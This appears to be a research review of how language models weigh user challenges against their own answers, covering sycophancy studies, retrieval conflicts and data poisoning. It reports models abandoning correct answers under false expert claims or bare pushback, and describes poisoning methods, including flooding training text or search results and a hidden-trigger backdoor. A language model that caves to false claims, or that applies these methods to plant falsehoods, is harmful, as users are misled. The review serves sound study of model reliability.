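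The model also has little of Lackey's other ingredient, knowledge of its own condition. People can usually tell when they are tired or drunk, but Cheang and colleagues found that a model's internal signals give little indication of mistakes like "Chicago". The most useful information a model has about itself is that its training text stops at a certain date, and this is often a reason to doubt its answer. Lies and jokes rarely explain a disagreement between friends over dinner, but they are common explanations when a stranger disagrees with a chatbot. This favours firmness by lowering the likelihood ratio of the objection, so it would apply equally to an answer the model was unsure of.

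### Why no fixed rule is best everywhere

In *Don't Pick a Winner*, Pham and Tran (2026) work out what happens when a system ignores how often the other source is right. They study models that answer using retrieved documents, which sometimes contradict what the model learned in training. A system scores 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and 0 for declining to answer. An answer with probability $q$ of being right therefore has an expected score of $2q - 1$, so the system should answer only when $q$ is above one half.

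Let $\pi$ be the share of documents that are right. A fixed rule may examine the document and the model's confidence in any amount of detail, but it takes no account of $\pi$. Its average score is

$$S(\pi) = \pi\,S(1) + (1-\pi)\,S(0),$$

where $S(1)$ is its score when every document is right and $S(0)$ its score when every document is wrong. Plotted against $\pi$, this is a straight line.

In the simplest case, the document and the model always disagree and exactly one of them is right. If $\pi$ is the share of documents that are right, always following the document scores $2\pi - 1$, which is 0.6 when 80% of documents are right and −0.6 when 20% are. Always following the model scores the reverse. Someone who knew $\pi$ could pick the better rule and score 0.6 in both settings. Plotted against $\pi$, the best attainable score is therefore a V that follows the higher of the two lines. With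 more rules to choose from, the V becomes a curve that is still convex, meaning it bends upward. A fixed rule's line can touch that curve but never rise above it, and a rule that is best in one setting falls below the curve wherever another rule is better.

How strongly the two sources disagree does not by itself show which is right, so measuring the disagreement may not replace an estimate of $\pi$. A method called AdaCAD uses the Jensen–Shannon divergence to compare the model's predictions for the next token with and without the document, and pushes the answer further toward the document the more the predictions differ. This measure is symmetric, so swapping the two sets of predictions leaves it unchanged. A right document that contradicts a mistaken model can therefore produce the same value as a wrong document that contradicts a correct model. Pham and Tran prove that if the measure is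 statistically unrelated to which source is right, no rule based on it can beat the best policy of always doing the same thing. In the odds formula, such a measure has a likelihood ratio of 1.

They tested these results on GRACE, a set of questions built from Wikidata. Each question comes with the correct facts, with a needed fact missing, with a false fact in its place, or with both the true and false versions. Since the question stays the same, any difference in score is due to the facts supplied. They ran thirteen existing methods on one or both of two models and scored each by the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. On Qwen3.5, the methods that follow the supplied facts, or let the model choose whether to, scored between 64 and 72 with correct facts and between −57 and −74 with false ones. Two methods that start from the model's own memory avoided those losses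 but scored only 40 and 1 with correct facts.

AdaCAD did badly in the way the theory predicts. When Llama 3.1 was given false facts, AdaCAD's average push toward them was 0.375 on questions the model could answer correctly by itself and 0.367 on questions it could not, a difference well within the margin of error. On the questions it could answer by itself, false facts led to wrong answers 70% of the time with AdaCAD, against 20% when the same model was simply told to weigh both sources. This comparison covers only false facts, while the theorem also covers conflicts in which the document is right and the model is wrong.

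The result about fixed rules applies directly to users if $\pi$ is replaced by the share of challenges that are right. Holding firm on every answer with a probability above 0.95 might work well for a public chatbot that attracts pranksters and badly for a hospital tool whose users are pharmacists. A rule that doesn't take the users into account can't be best for both, whatever its cut-off.

The result about symmetric measures counts against treating a claim as suspect merely because it is far from what the model expected, since a true report of a surprising event and an outrageous lie may be equally far from it. The result does not count against holding firm on high-probability answers, because an answer's probability is evidence about one particular side of the disagreement.

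Other parts of the argument fit users less well. The straight line depends on the assumption that settings differ only in how often the source is right, and right and wrong sources otherwise look the same everywhere. But a pharmacist's honest mistakes don't look much like a prankster's inventions. People also adapt. If a model gives way to anyone who claims to be a doctor, more people will claim to be doctors. The false facts in GRACE were also sometimes crude. About 15% of them replaced the right answer with George Washington, in one case naming him as a child of the Nigerian musician Fela Kuti. A person trying to mislead a model would choose something more plausible. However, a user can answer a follow-up question, so a model talking to a person need not decide at once. Pham and Tran's system, which takes $\pi$ as a setting, doesn't have that option.

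### How real models compare with the standard

To compare a model with Bayes' rule, researchers need to know the likelihood ratio of the objection. In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) set it themselves by inventing the adviser that objected. They asked Gemma 3 12B, a small open model from Google, to choose between two possible latitudes for a city. They then told it which option another model had chosen and what percentage of the time that model was right, having made up both details. They showed Gemma its own first answer in some trials and replaced it with "xx" in others.

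With two options, advice from someone who is right 70% of the time has a likelihood ratio of 0.7/0.3, or about 2.3. An ideal reasoner would switch only if its initial confidence was below the adviser's accuracy. The table compares the adviser's accuracy with the initial confidence at which Gemma switched half the time after opposing advice, when its first answer was hidden. The last column converts Gemma's switching point into odds, which equal the likelihood ratio the advice would have needed to justify switching at that point.

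| Adviser's accuracy | Actual likelihood ratio | Ideal switching point | Gemma's switching point | Ratio that would justify it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | 0.50 | 0.77 | 3.3 |
| 60% | 1.5 | 0.60 | 0.92 | 11.5 |
| 70% | 2.3 | 0.70 | 0.96 | 24 |

An adviser who is right half the time on a two-way choice is no better than a coin, so their advice has a ratio of 1, like the fabricator's. Gemma still gave way to such advice on answers that deserved much more confidence. Kumaran and colleagues describe the change as cliff-like, with Gemma almost always giving in below the switching point and resisting above it. An ideal reasoner who must pick one option also switches at a single point, but Gemma's was in the wrong place. Its confidence also moved too far, falling after opposing advice by about 2.6 times as much as Bayes' rule allows, but rising after supporting advice by only about 1.1 times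 the correct amount.

Seeing its own first answer had the opposite effect. Across all kinds of advice, Gemma changed its answer in 32.5% of trials when the first answer was hidden and 13.1% when it was visible. The visible answer raised its confidence by 0.21 on average, although it contained no new information. The effect disappeared when the researchers attributed the first answer to a different model, so Gemma was not simply favoring any answer it was shown. Christensen uses almost the same case to show that seeing your own answer should not make you more confident in it. If you work out that your share is $43, noticing that you got $43 gives you no new reason to believe it.

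In ordinary chats, the model's earlier answer is visible, so the two errors push its confidence in opposite directions. With opposing advice, Gemma's final confidence was on average 0.09 too high when its answer was visible and 0.30 too low when it was hidden. Even when the average is close to the ideal, the model may still move too far or not far enough in many individual cases. GPT-4o showed both errors too. Much newer models have since replaced these, and an adviser with a stated accuracy is a much simpler source than a person who is annoyed or claims to be a nurse.

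For real users, nobody can state the likelihood ratio in advance. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, therefore use the model's own estimates. The model estimates how likely an outcome is, how likely a piece of evidence would be if the outcome occurred, and how likely the evidence would be if it did not. They use Bayes' rule to calculate how confident the model should be after seeing the evidence, then compare the result with its stated confidence. This comparison doesn't require an agreed answer, so they could test the model on predictions of how a conversation will end and judgments of whether an action is moral or culturally acceptable.

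The models gave their final estimate under three conditions: with nobody's opinion, with the opinion of a named third person, and with the same opinion stated as the user's own. Comparing the last two separates deference to the user from ordinary respect for opinions. Changing the name to "I" shifted every model toward the opinion. The shift was equivalent to an extra likelihood ratio of only about 1.07 or 1.08 for Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-4o mini. For Llama 3.2, the ratio was about 1.9 with 3 billion parameters and 3.2 with 1 billion. The smallest model treated the word "I" as almost as informative as the ordinary passenger's testimony about the fare.

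The shift sometimes made the models more consistent with Bayes' rule. The user's opinion usually increased the error when a model had already moved too far in response to the evidence, but reduced it when the model had moved too little. For GPT-4o mini, the two effects nearly cancelled out. Atwell and colleagues regard the improvement as luck, because the model gets nearer to the right figure for a bad reason.

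Reading these figures as pure sycophancy has two problems. A user may know more about their own conversation or culture than a stranger called Emma, in which case it is reasonable to give their opinion some extra weight. The ideal figure also accounts for the evidence but not the opinion, so a model that sensibly gave a little weight to an informed person's view would count as making an error. Training against this standard can also have side effects. After Atwell and colleagues trained the smallest Llama model on its own most consistent estimates, the extra effect of the user's opinion fell by about nine tenths. But the third person's opinion, which had barely affected the model's estimates before, nearly doubled the odds.

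## Testing firmness against false and fabricated claims

Researchers can test a model's firmness by giving it claims they know to be false and counting how often it accepts them. Few also record the probability the model assigned to its own answer beforehand, so most of these tests can't show whether models are firmer on answers to which they assign higher probability. The fullest evidence on that link comes from a 2024 experiment in which the false claims came from documents instead of users.

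### Altered documents

*ClashEval* (Wu, Wu and Zou, 2024) tested six models on 1,294 questions about drug doses, news, sports records, dates, names and places. GPT-4o wrote each question and its reference answer from a web page. The models answered each question first without the relevant passage and then with it, either intact or altered. The researchers altered passages by multiplying a number by a factor between 0.1 and 10, moving a year by up to a century, or replacing a name with a slight, significant or comical variant, such as Rob Greene, Bilgorn Grevalle or Blob Lawnface for Bob Green.

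One question asked for the maximum daily dose of olanzapine, an antipsychotic drug, for agitation. The reference answer is 30 mg, but GPT-4o answered 20 mg without a passage. It accepted 30 from the intact passage and 45 from an altered one, but went back to 20 when the passage gave 3, 12 or 300. More generally, the further an altered value was from the truth, the less often the models adopted it. This protects well against crude fabrications, but a reader would probably catch 300 mg too, and the 45 mg that GPT-4o accepted is harder to spot.

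A measure from *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) helps explain why plausible errors get through. It defines a model's firmness as the lead of its own answer over the suggested one, in log-probability:

$$\text{lead} = \ln P(\text{own answer}) - \ln P(\text{suggested answer}).$$

To make the model switch to a suggested answer, the user's message must shift the odds toward that answer by at least the ratio of the model's initial probability for its own answer to its initial probability for the suggested one. If the model gives its own answer a probability of 0.90 and the suggested answer 0.09, the message has to multiply the odds by 10. If the suggested answer has only 0.0009, the message has to multiply them by 1,000. A rule based only on the 0.90 treats these two cases alike. Under Bayes' rule, too, switching to a more plausible answer takes less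 evidence, so no adjustment of the threshold will make small, believable errors easy to resist.

For models whose token probabilities were available, Wu and colleagues compared the probability of the model's unaided answer with how often it followed the passage. They averaged the log-probabilities of the answer's tokens and sorted the answers into ten equal probability bands between 0 and 1. In all six subjects, models followed the passage less often when their own answer was more probable, with slopes from −0.1 to −0.45. At the steepest slope, an extra 0.10 of probability went with 4.5 fewer adoptions per hundred cases. The difference in adoption rate between answers with probabilities near 0 and near 1 was therefore at most 45 percentage points, and only 10 at the shallowest slope.

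So these models already showed some likelihood-grounded steadfastness, though rather weakly. When the prompt invited GPT-4 to use its reasonable judgment, it followed the passage less often, and its resistance rose more steeply with probability, than when the prompt ordered it to stick strictly to the passage. But the slopes measure agreement with a passage whether or not the passage is right, so they show that resistance rises with probability but not whether the models resisted when they should have.

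### Keeping the more probable answer

Wu and colleagues tested a simple correction that uses token probabilities to choose between the two answers. The model answers once without the passage and once with it, and a program keeps the answer with the higher average token probability.

This simple version favours the passage too much, because answers given with a passage nearly all have probabilities close to 1, while unaided answers are spread almost evenly from 0 to 1. A second version therefore compares how each answer ranks among answers of the same type. Suppose an unaided answer has a probability of 0.90, higher than 88% of the model's other unaided answers, and the answer with the passage has 0.97, higher than only 40% of the other answers given with a passage. The simple version picks the passage's answer, and the second version picks the model's own. The paper calls the second version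 calibrated, although it does not check how often the answers are right.

For GPT-4o, the results were:

| | Accuracy | Wrongly adopted the passage's answer | Wrongly kept its own answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 61.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Higher probability wins | 69.3% | 19.4% | 4.3% |
| Higher rank wins | 75.4% | 10.7% | 8.5% |

These are percentages of all the cases in which only the model or only the passage was right. The two kinds of case were about equally common, so each error rate roughly doubles when measured only over the cases where that error was possible. Measured that way, wrong adoption fell from about 61% to 21%, and wrong refusal rose from about 4% to 17%. The probabilities clearly carried some information about which answer was right, because accuracy was only 57.5% when the researchers replaced answers at random until wrong refusals reached the same 8.5%.

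The correction's value depends on how often the passage is right. By these figures, it prevents about 39 wrong adoptions in every 100 cases where the model is right, and adds about 13 wrong refusals in every 100 where the passage is right. It therefore causes more errors than it prevents once the passage is right in more than about three out of four conflicts. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their documents contain more errors than usual, and a hospital's drug database is presumably right far more often than three times in four when it contradicts a chatbot.

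A single cut-off would also work badly across subjects. GPT-4o's unaided answers about names had an average probability of 0.85, but only 44.5% were right. Its answers about sports records averaged 0.50, and 62.8% were right. A rule of defending answers above 0.80 would therefore cover the typical name but not the typical sports record, even though the sports answers were right more often. Llama 3's answers about names had an average probability of 0.77, and only 16.5% were right. Many of these questions concern people and places that few documents mention, and for them a high probability was a poor guide to accuracy.

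The reference answers also contain errors. One of the paper's illustrations gives 49.45 seconds as the Olympic record for 10,000 metres of speed skating, which would require an average speed of about 730 km an hour. The scoring would have penalised a model for rejecting this time.

### What later work found

On a newer small model, the correction made results worse when passages had been altered, which is the situation it was meant for. Pham and Tran retested it in 2026 on Llama 3.1 with 10,942 pairs of questions and passages, 89% of them altered, again scoring right answers minus wrong ones. With altered passages, the model scored −72.9 with the correction and −55.0 when it just read the passage. With intact passages, the scores were 76.6 and 75.3.

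The original test counted only cases where either the model's answer or the passage was right. The retest counted all cases, including the many where a small model can't answer correctly and the passage is false. Choosing the more probable of two wrong answers gains nothing, and it can lose points when the model could have declined, because this scoring doesn't penalize declining. The method with the best overall score on these questions never read the passage and often declined to answer. It scored about −9 whether the passage was intact or altered.

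Newer methods mix the two sources in varying proportions. *CoCoA* (2025) combines the model's next-token probabilities with and without the passage, adjusting the mix at each token according to how confident each set of predictions is and how much they differ. *When Context Misleads* (2026) adds a starting level of trust in the document, set at 0.9 if the user wants the model to follow the document and 0.3 if the user wants the truth, though strong confidence on either side can outweigh it. This starting level is a rough estimate of the share of documents that are right, which is missing from Pham and Tran's argument, but a developer still has to choose the two numbers.

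### Claims from supposed experts

People pressure a model in different ways than documents do, such as by claiming authority or just saying no. *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025) asked 22 models 1,302 multiple-choice questions from 13 subjects, once plainly and once with a false claim from a supposed expert. In a medical question, for instance, an "experienced physician" was confident in a wrong option. The claim came with the question, before the model had given any answer in that conversation.

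The main measure is the follow rate, the share of questions on which the model gave the expert's wrong option. It ranged from 4% for GPT-5 to 80% for GPT-4 and 94% for a small Qwen model. Some of these answers would have been wrong anyway. GPT-5 gave the expert's option 47 times, but in 35 of those cases it had chosen the same option without any prompting. The wrong-flip rate is the share of initially correct answers that the model abandoned for the expert's option. It was about 0.8% for GPT-5, 4% for GPT-4.1, 7% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 75% for GPT-4.

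Celebi and colleagues measured token probabilities for most of the models, but they report how far the probabilities moved, not whether a high initial probability predicted resistance. On average, the false claim lowered GPT-4's probability for the right answer by 0.51 and raised its probability for the expert's option by 0.69. GPT-4 was more confident in its wrong answers under pressure (0.95) than in its right answers without it (0.87). A rule for holding firm therefore has to use the probability from before the user makes a claim. If the system recalculates it afterwards, a single confident false claim can make the rule protect the wrong answer, and the model will then resist the next user message that corrects it.

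Resistance varied by subject. GPT-5 followed none of the false claims in elementary mathematics but 9% of those in a category called global facts, its highest rate in any subject. GPT-4.1 followed 15% in that category. Celebi and colleagues suggest that models have little knowledge to rely on when a fact is obscure, and they see a general tendency to conform more where knowledge is less certain. This fits the slopes in the altered-document experiment, and it means that a rule based on probability helps least with rarely documented facts. Knowing a subject does not guarantee resistance either. GPT-4 answered about 85% of international law questions correctly without interference, but it followed 94% of the false claims about them.

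### Bare challenges

A user who says only "Are you sure?" or "You are wrong!" gives no evidence and names no alternative. Saadat and Nemzer tried both phrases on models answering 200 math and reasoning questions. The table shows how many right answers each model gave up and how many wrong ones it corrected.

| Model | Right at first | "Are you sure?" | "You are wrong!" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | lost 2, repaired 7 | lost 14, repaired 11 |
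| GPT-5.2 | 133 | lost 72, repaired 6 | lost 30, repaired 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | lost 9, repaired 10 | lost 93, repaired 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | lost 6, repaired 12 | lost 14, repaired 18 |

GPT-5.2 abandoned more than half of its correct answers in response to a mild question, but far fewer in response to a flat contradiction. Claude showed the opposite pattern. If each answer had a fixed amount of firmness, the contradiction should have changed at least as many answers as the question did in both models. It seems more likely that the two models learned different ways of responding to such phrases.

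In a separate run, each model rated its confidence from 1 to 100, and this stated confidence can differ from answer probability. A model gained its rating in points for a right answer and lost it for a wrong one. Gemini had the best total, 13,795, which Saadat and Nemzer take as a sign that its confidence is well matched to its accuracy. But Gemini got 169 answers right and 31 wrong, so it would have scored 13,800 by giving a rating of 100 every time. Its total is therefore no evidence that it rated its right answers higher than its wrong ones, and can't be used to explain why it was so stable.

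Whether a bare challenge helps or harms overall is a matter of arithmetic. Let $a$ be the share of first answers that are right, $b$ the share of right answers that the model then loses, and $c$ the share of wrong answers that it repairs. Accuracy changes by

$$(1-a)\,c - a\,b,$$

which is positive only when $c/b$ is greater than $a/(1-a)$. A model that is right 90% of the time has to repair its wrong answers at nine times the rate at which it loses right ones. After "Are you sure?", Gemini needed a ratio of about 5.5 and achieved 19. GPT-5.2 needed about 2 and achieved 0.17. The more accurate a model becomes, the more it has to lose from empty challenges, which is a good argument for firmness in general.

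It may be better still to let the model check its work. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) challenged Qwen models without giving them any information and varied how much they could write before settling on a final answer. With 96 tokens, accuracy fell by 0.1 to 2.6 points, and the drop was clear for only one model. With 1,024 tokens, accuracy rose by 3.8 to 5.7 points. So when a model can work out the answer, an empty challenge can help or harm depending on whether the model has room to redo its reasoning. There is less to redo when a model is recalling a fact, and in the question-answering tests of *Not One Belief* (2026), empty challenges turned right answers wrong but did not correct wrong ones.

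The best recent evidence on how a model's certainty affects its firmness comes from *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (Huang and Zhang, 2026). Huang and Zhang ran about 760,000 replays on eleven leading models. Each replay gave the model a question, an answer it had committed to and one scripted line from a user, and they compared the outcome with an identical conversation without the line. The line had several times more effect when the model was close to the boundary between two answers than when it was far from it. Yet where the models were most affected, about half of the total effect came from questions on which they had been certain.

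Defenders of the rule can cite both parts of that finding. Models are more likely to keep answers they are certain of, but they still abandon enough of them that a deliberate rule could help. The same problem appears in smaller models. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) kept only questions that a model still answered correctly after the researchers swapped the options around, and found that an objection with no argument behind it made Llama 3.1 abandon 39% of these answers, though a Mistral model abandoned only 11%.

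### Well-documented facts under repeated pressure

Climate science should be an easy case for the rule, because its main findings appear in a great many documents that draw on many separate lines of measurement. In November 2026, UNESCO and University College London published *Can We Trust AI on Climate?*, a report on up to 33 models. The best models answered 88 to 96% of textbook-style questions correctly, according to Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026). The researchers then challenged correct answers from 15 models, first with simple disagreement, then with claimed expertise and fabricated evidence. Every model gave way at some point, and some endorsed the claim that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change. Accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when users disagreed, according to Heath's *AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information*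 (2026).

Of the answers that changed, about eight in ten did so at the first sign of disagreement, before the user had offered anything resembling evidence. A rule with even a modest threshold would have prevented these reversals if the original answers had a high probability. That is plausible for the role of carbon dioxide, but the published figures don't include probabilities. The remaining reversals happened only after the user invented credentials or evidence. In those cases, a high threshold helps only if the system also has some way of judging whether the credentials and evidence are real.

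This protection would probably vary across languages. Global Issues reports that models averaged 88.6% accuracy in English and 78.3% in Swahili. If answers in Swahili also have lower probabilities, a model following a probability-based rule would defend the same fact less firmly in Swahili than in English.

A model that resists a false claim once may still give way when the user repeats it. If a model had a 5% chance of giving way each time a user pushed, and each push were independent, a user who pushed twenty times would succeed 64% of the time. Real pushes are not independent, but the calculation shows why a low rate of giving way after one false claim, like GPT-5's, is weak evidence that a model would resist a persistent user. Repeating an unsupported claim adds no evidence, so a rule can ignore repeats and compare only new evidence with the threshold.

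### Corrections that readers miss

Holding on to the right answer is of little use if the user doesn't notice it. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) examined this with seven models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in English, German, Chinese, Hindi and Yoruba. Some prompts asked directly whether a statement was true. In others, a student asked for search terms or a professor asked for academic papers, and the false statement was only part of the request. A student might say they had learned from a textbook that sunspots increase every hundred years.

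The models pushed back in 65.3% of their replies to the students and professors. Most models did so much less often than when someone directly asked them to check the statement, so they often failed to mention errors that they could identify. They objected less when the statement supposedly came from a textbook than when it supposedly came from a friend. They mixed criticism with praise or agreement in 29.4% of replies, and Gemini did so in 60.1% of its replies.

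Three hundred people then rated how accurate some false statements were, before and after reading a model's reply. Among English and German speakers, only an explicit refutation reliably lowered the ratings. Even then, participants rated the statement inaccurate in fewer than half of their final ratings (46.7% in English and 43.8% in German). After indirect criticism, the figure was about 29% in both languages. Among Chinese speakers, ratings changed significantly only when the reply agreed first and then criticised indirectly. The replies to these requests averaged 47 lines, of which two or three contained the objection.

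Starting the models' replies with "Wait a minute" made objections more common and often more direct, although it also led the models to object to some true statements. The test did not measure answer probabilities, but the finding affects how to apply a rule about firmness. A model can use a threshold to decide whether to keep its answer, but whether anyone learns from that answer depends on how the model words it.

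### Is giving way the commoner failure?

Defenders of the rule can cite these results in response to worries about stubborn models. If models abandon right answers much more often than they keep wrong ones, making them firmer corrects the more common error.

The altered-document experiment, which tested both errors, supports this. When only the model was right, the six models adopted the passage's answer in 31 to 63% of cases. When only the passage was right, they kept their own answer in 4 to 7%. But some of this apparent weakness was obedience, because the standard prompt told the models to use the passage to answer the question. A user who merely disagrees has not given that instruction.

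The other tests can't settle the comparison, because most of them never gave a model a correct suggestion to reject.

| Test | False claim or challenge | Probability measured | How a model that never changed its answer would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and colleagues | Altered passage | Token probability of the model's own answer | Wrong whenever only the passage is right |
| Celebi and colleagues | Supposed expert | Shifts in token probability, for most models | No right answers lost |
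| Saadat and Nemzer | Bare challenge | None, only stated confidence | No right answers lost, none repaired |
| *Pushback in a Haystack* | False statement inside a request | None | Does not apply, as there is no earlier answer |
| Climate study, in Global Issues | Disagreement, then invented expertise and evidence | None reported | No right answers lost |

A model that ignored every user would score very well in the expert-claim and climate tests. The results are strong evidence that many models give way too easily to false claims, but they don't show how those models respond to true ones. The balance between giving way too easily and resisting too much may also be changing. GPT-5 almost never abandoned a right answer in the expert-claim test, and in Shapira and colleagues' tests the firmer of two Claude models was also slower to accept credible suggestions.

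The rank-based correction made Llama 3 and GPT-3.5 more accurate, but the added firmness alone was enough to make wrongly keeping their own answers a more common error than wrongly adopting the passage's. Llama 3's rate of wrongly adopting the passage's answer fell from 26.4% to 11.1%, while its rate of wrongly keeping its own rose from 2.1% to 18.8%. For GPT-3.5, the first rate fell from 31.3% to 11.0% and the second rose from 2.8% to 14.7%.

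## When false claims reach the training text or the search results

Holding firm on high-probability answers protects a model from users who argue for something false, but not from people who put false text into its training data or search results. If enough false text gets in, the falsehood becomes the high-probability answer, and the model then holds firm against users who correct it.

In the earlier example, nine of ten pages list a town's bus fare as $2 and one lists it as $3, so a model gives $2 a probability of 0.9. Suppose $2 is correct. If 0.9 is also the chance of being right, only an objection with a likelihood ratio above 9 should change the answer, so a fabricator who insists on $3 can't change it. He then publishes 80 pages that list the fare as $3. Now 81 of the 90 pages are wrong, the model gives $3 a probability of 0.9, and anyone who says $2 needs a ratio above 9. The ordinary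 passenger has a ratio of 4 and the woman who says she drives the route has about 8.5, so neither can correct the answer.

The 80 pages have one author and are worth no more as evidence than his word, but the probability doesn't show that. How many pages he needs depends on how many true ones exist. If $N$ pages state the truth, a falsehood reaches probability $q$ when the number of false pages is

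$$F = N \times \frac{q}{1-q},$$

which is nine false pages for every true one at $q = 0.9$. A fare on nine pages takes 81, and a fact on 9,000 pages takes 81,000. Developers filter their text and remove duplicates, so the real numbers would differ, but subjects with little text should still be much easier to flood.

### Training on false statements

Developers often update a model by training it further on newer text. Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026), in *Layer of Truth*, tested what happens when that text contradicts facts the model already knows. They used four small Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, and 52 facts, each paired with a plausible false version, such as Marseille instead of Paris as the capital of France. They wrote both versions up in formats such as news stories, forum posts and encyclopedia entries, and varied the share of texts that were false.

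| Share of false versions in the new text | Answers that gave the false version |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5–9% |
| 50% | 27–33% |
| 90% or 100% | over 55%, with a peak of about 64% |

Answers that matched neither version stayed at roughly 25 to 35% throughout, so the false text mostly replaced right answers with wrong ones and did not make the models noticeably more hesitant. Churina and colleagues also tracked the log-probability of the true answer minus that of the false one. This difference tended to stay steady for a long stretch and then abruptly turn negative, after which a model following the rule defends the falsehood. For a while the models could justify their new answers, for example by saying that helium has four protons (it has two). With more training, the justifications broke down into repetition.

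Common, concrete facts shifted more than specialised ones, even though earlier experiments found that well-documented facts resist a false statement in the prompt. The new training text contained only statements about the 52 facts, whereas a real update would also include plenty of ordinary writing about cheetahs or Paris, which might counteract the false versions. The experiment suggests that past repetition does little to protect a fact if the new text is mostly wrong about it. It doesn't show how hard it would be to make the new text mostly wrong about Paris, or how much larger models would shift.

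A model that has learned a falsehood this way can also be hard to talk out of it. In *Can You Make Models Believe False Facts in the Prompt?*, Sutradhar and Roger (2026) looked for ways to give models invented beliefs for safety tests. In one comparison, a user asked a model whether it was sure and then said that authoritative sources contradicted it. Models trained on documents that treated an invented fact as true stuck to it more often than a model that had only read the fact in its prompt. The researchers also found that signals inside the models linked to words such as "false" and "wrong" appeared when a model dealt with other false claims, but were weak for the one it had trained on.

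In *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, Alber and colleagues (2025) replaced 0.001% of the tokens in a training set with medical misinformation. According to the review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice*, harmful responses rose by 4.8%, while scores on standard language tests did not change. The misinformation's share of the text on the same subject matters more than its share of the whole training set. If true text about a certain drug makes up 0.001% of the tokens, the same amount of misinformation about that drug would match it in volume. Alber and colleagues counted medical terms in the Pile, a public training set, and found that words related to depression, strokes and blood pressure were among the most frequent, and the names of specific medicines were among the rarest.

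As a remedy, the researchers compared the model's responses with a database of established medical relationships. This check caught 91.9% of the unsafe responses, and 81.3% of the responses it flagged were unsafe. Because it doesn't rely on the model's answer probabilities, it can still work after a falsehood has become the most probable answer.

### The Pravda network

The best-known attempt to influence chatbots by flooding the web is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 pro-Kremlin websites. They mostly republish Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers, according to Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025). NewsGuard, which rates the reliability of news sites, reported in March 2025 that the network had published 3.6 million articles in a year and that leading chatbots repeated its narratives in 33% of their responses. Meduza's *Russian disinformation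 network flooded training data to manipulate Western AI chatbots* (2025) reports that the American Sunlight Project, a nonprofit, had already concluded that the sites were probably meant for AI systems rather than human readers.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, found a much lower figure. They asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Of these, 5% supported a false claim, and 8% cited a Pravda site, usually while disputing the claim or calling it unverified. They criticize NewsGuard for not publishing all its questions or its scoring method, for choosing obscure questions, and for counting answers that labelled a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it.

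In their own test, Alyukov and colleagues found that the Pravda citations came almost entirely from questions about details that mainstream outlets had not covered. They conclude that the cause is usually a "data void", a subject on which little reliable text exists, and not successful manipulation. Only three of their 13 questions were about widely debunked claims, so the comparison is small. The two explanations are also compatible. A network that publishes millions of articles a year will be the only source on many minor subjects, whether or not anyone planned it, and a model that holds firm on what it found there makes the same mistake either way.

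Those tests mainly concern what chatbots find when they search. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) examined training text by searching Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. The archive held 37 pages from the English-language Pravda site in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later, still a tiny fraction of the roughly 2 billion pages in each monthly release.

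A model doesn't necessarily learn everything in the archive. When DFRLab gave Llama 3.1 the first sentence of an article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed American biological laboratories in Ukraine, the model completed the article almost word for word. But the same method recovered nothing from another Russian operation with nearly 10,000 archived pages. Most Pravda articles appeared after Llama 3.1's knowledge cutoff of December 2023, so the test couldn't measure their effect. Even a model that can recite an article may reject its claims when asked about them.

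DFRLab also cites a finding that 250 malicious documents are enough to compromise a large model. In that experiment, models learned to react to a hidden trigger phrase that no other training text covered, so we can't use the figure to estimate how many pages it would take to change a model's answer about a well-documented fact.

The evidence that ordinary state media affects models through training is stronger. *State media control influences large language models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, 2026) compared a public collection of Chinese training text with news that the Chinese state had scripted or selected. About 1.6% of the documents shared long passages with that news, but among documents that named political leaders or institutions, the figure was 3 to 24%, depending on the name. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so a developer who blocked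 those sites would miss most of them.

They then trained an open model further on scripted articles. After 6,400 of them, it answered questions about China's government more favourably than the original model almost 80% of the time. Other Chinese text had a smaller effect in the same direction. A description of a government is harder to mark right or wrong than an answer about the capital of France, but the result still shows that a modest amount of text can shift a model on the subjects where that text is concentrated.

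### What chatbots do with planted claims

NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) is more reassuring about current products. NPR and NewsGuard took 15 false narratives that Russia, China, Iran or their allies had spread since December 2025 and wrote a neutral question and a leading one about each. In July 2026 they put all 30 questions to ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot, Meta AI, Grok and Claude, each with web access. One narrative blamed Ukraine for shelling a historic monastery that Russia had hit. When asked why Ukraine had bombed it, all six chatbots replied that Ukraine had not done so.

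On average, the chatbots debunked the claims about three-quarters of the time. To count as a debunking, an answer had to correct the claim at the start, assess it accurately and reach the right conclusion. The AI summaries that search engines place above their results did worse. Google's mostly debunked the claims, while Bing's, which appeared for fewer than half of the questions, mostly failed to. DuckDuckGo's fell between the two. NPR also counted answers that didn't challenge the falsehood at all. Chatbots gave such answers less often than ordinary search results did, and the AI summaries gave them more often. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many of the "failed" responses gave useful context.

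Firmness probably contributed little to the chatbots' success, because the narratives were at most a few months old and the models' training text is unlikely to have covered many of them. The chatbots did well largely by judging what they found, as when ChatGPT noted that the figures for an anti-government petition in Taiwan seemed to come from Chinese state media. There was also good material for them to find, because NewsGuard had already written a fact check on every narrative.

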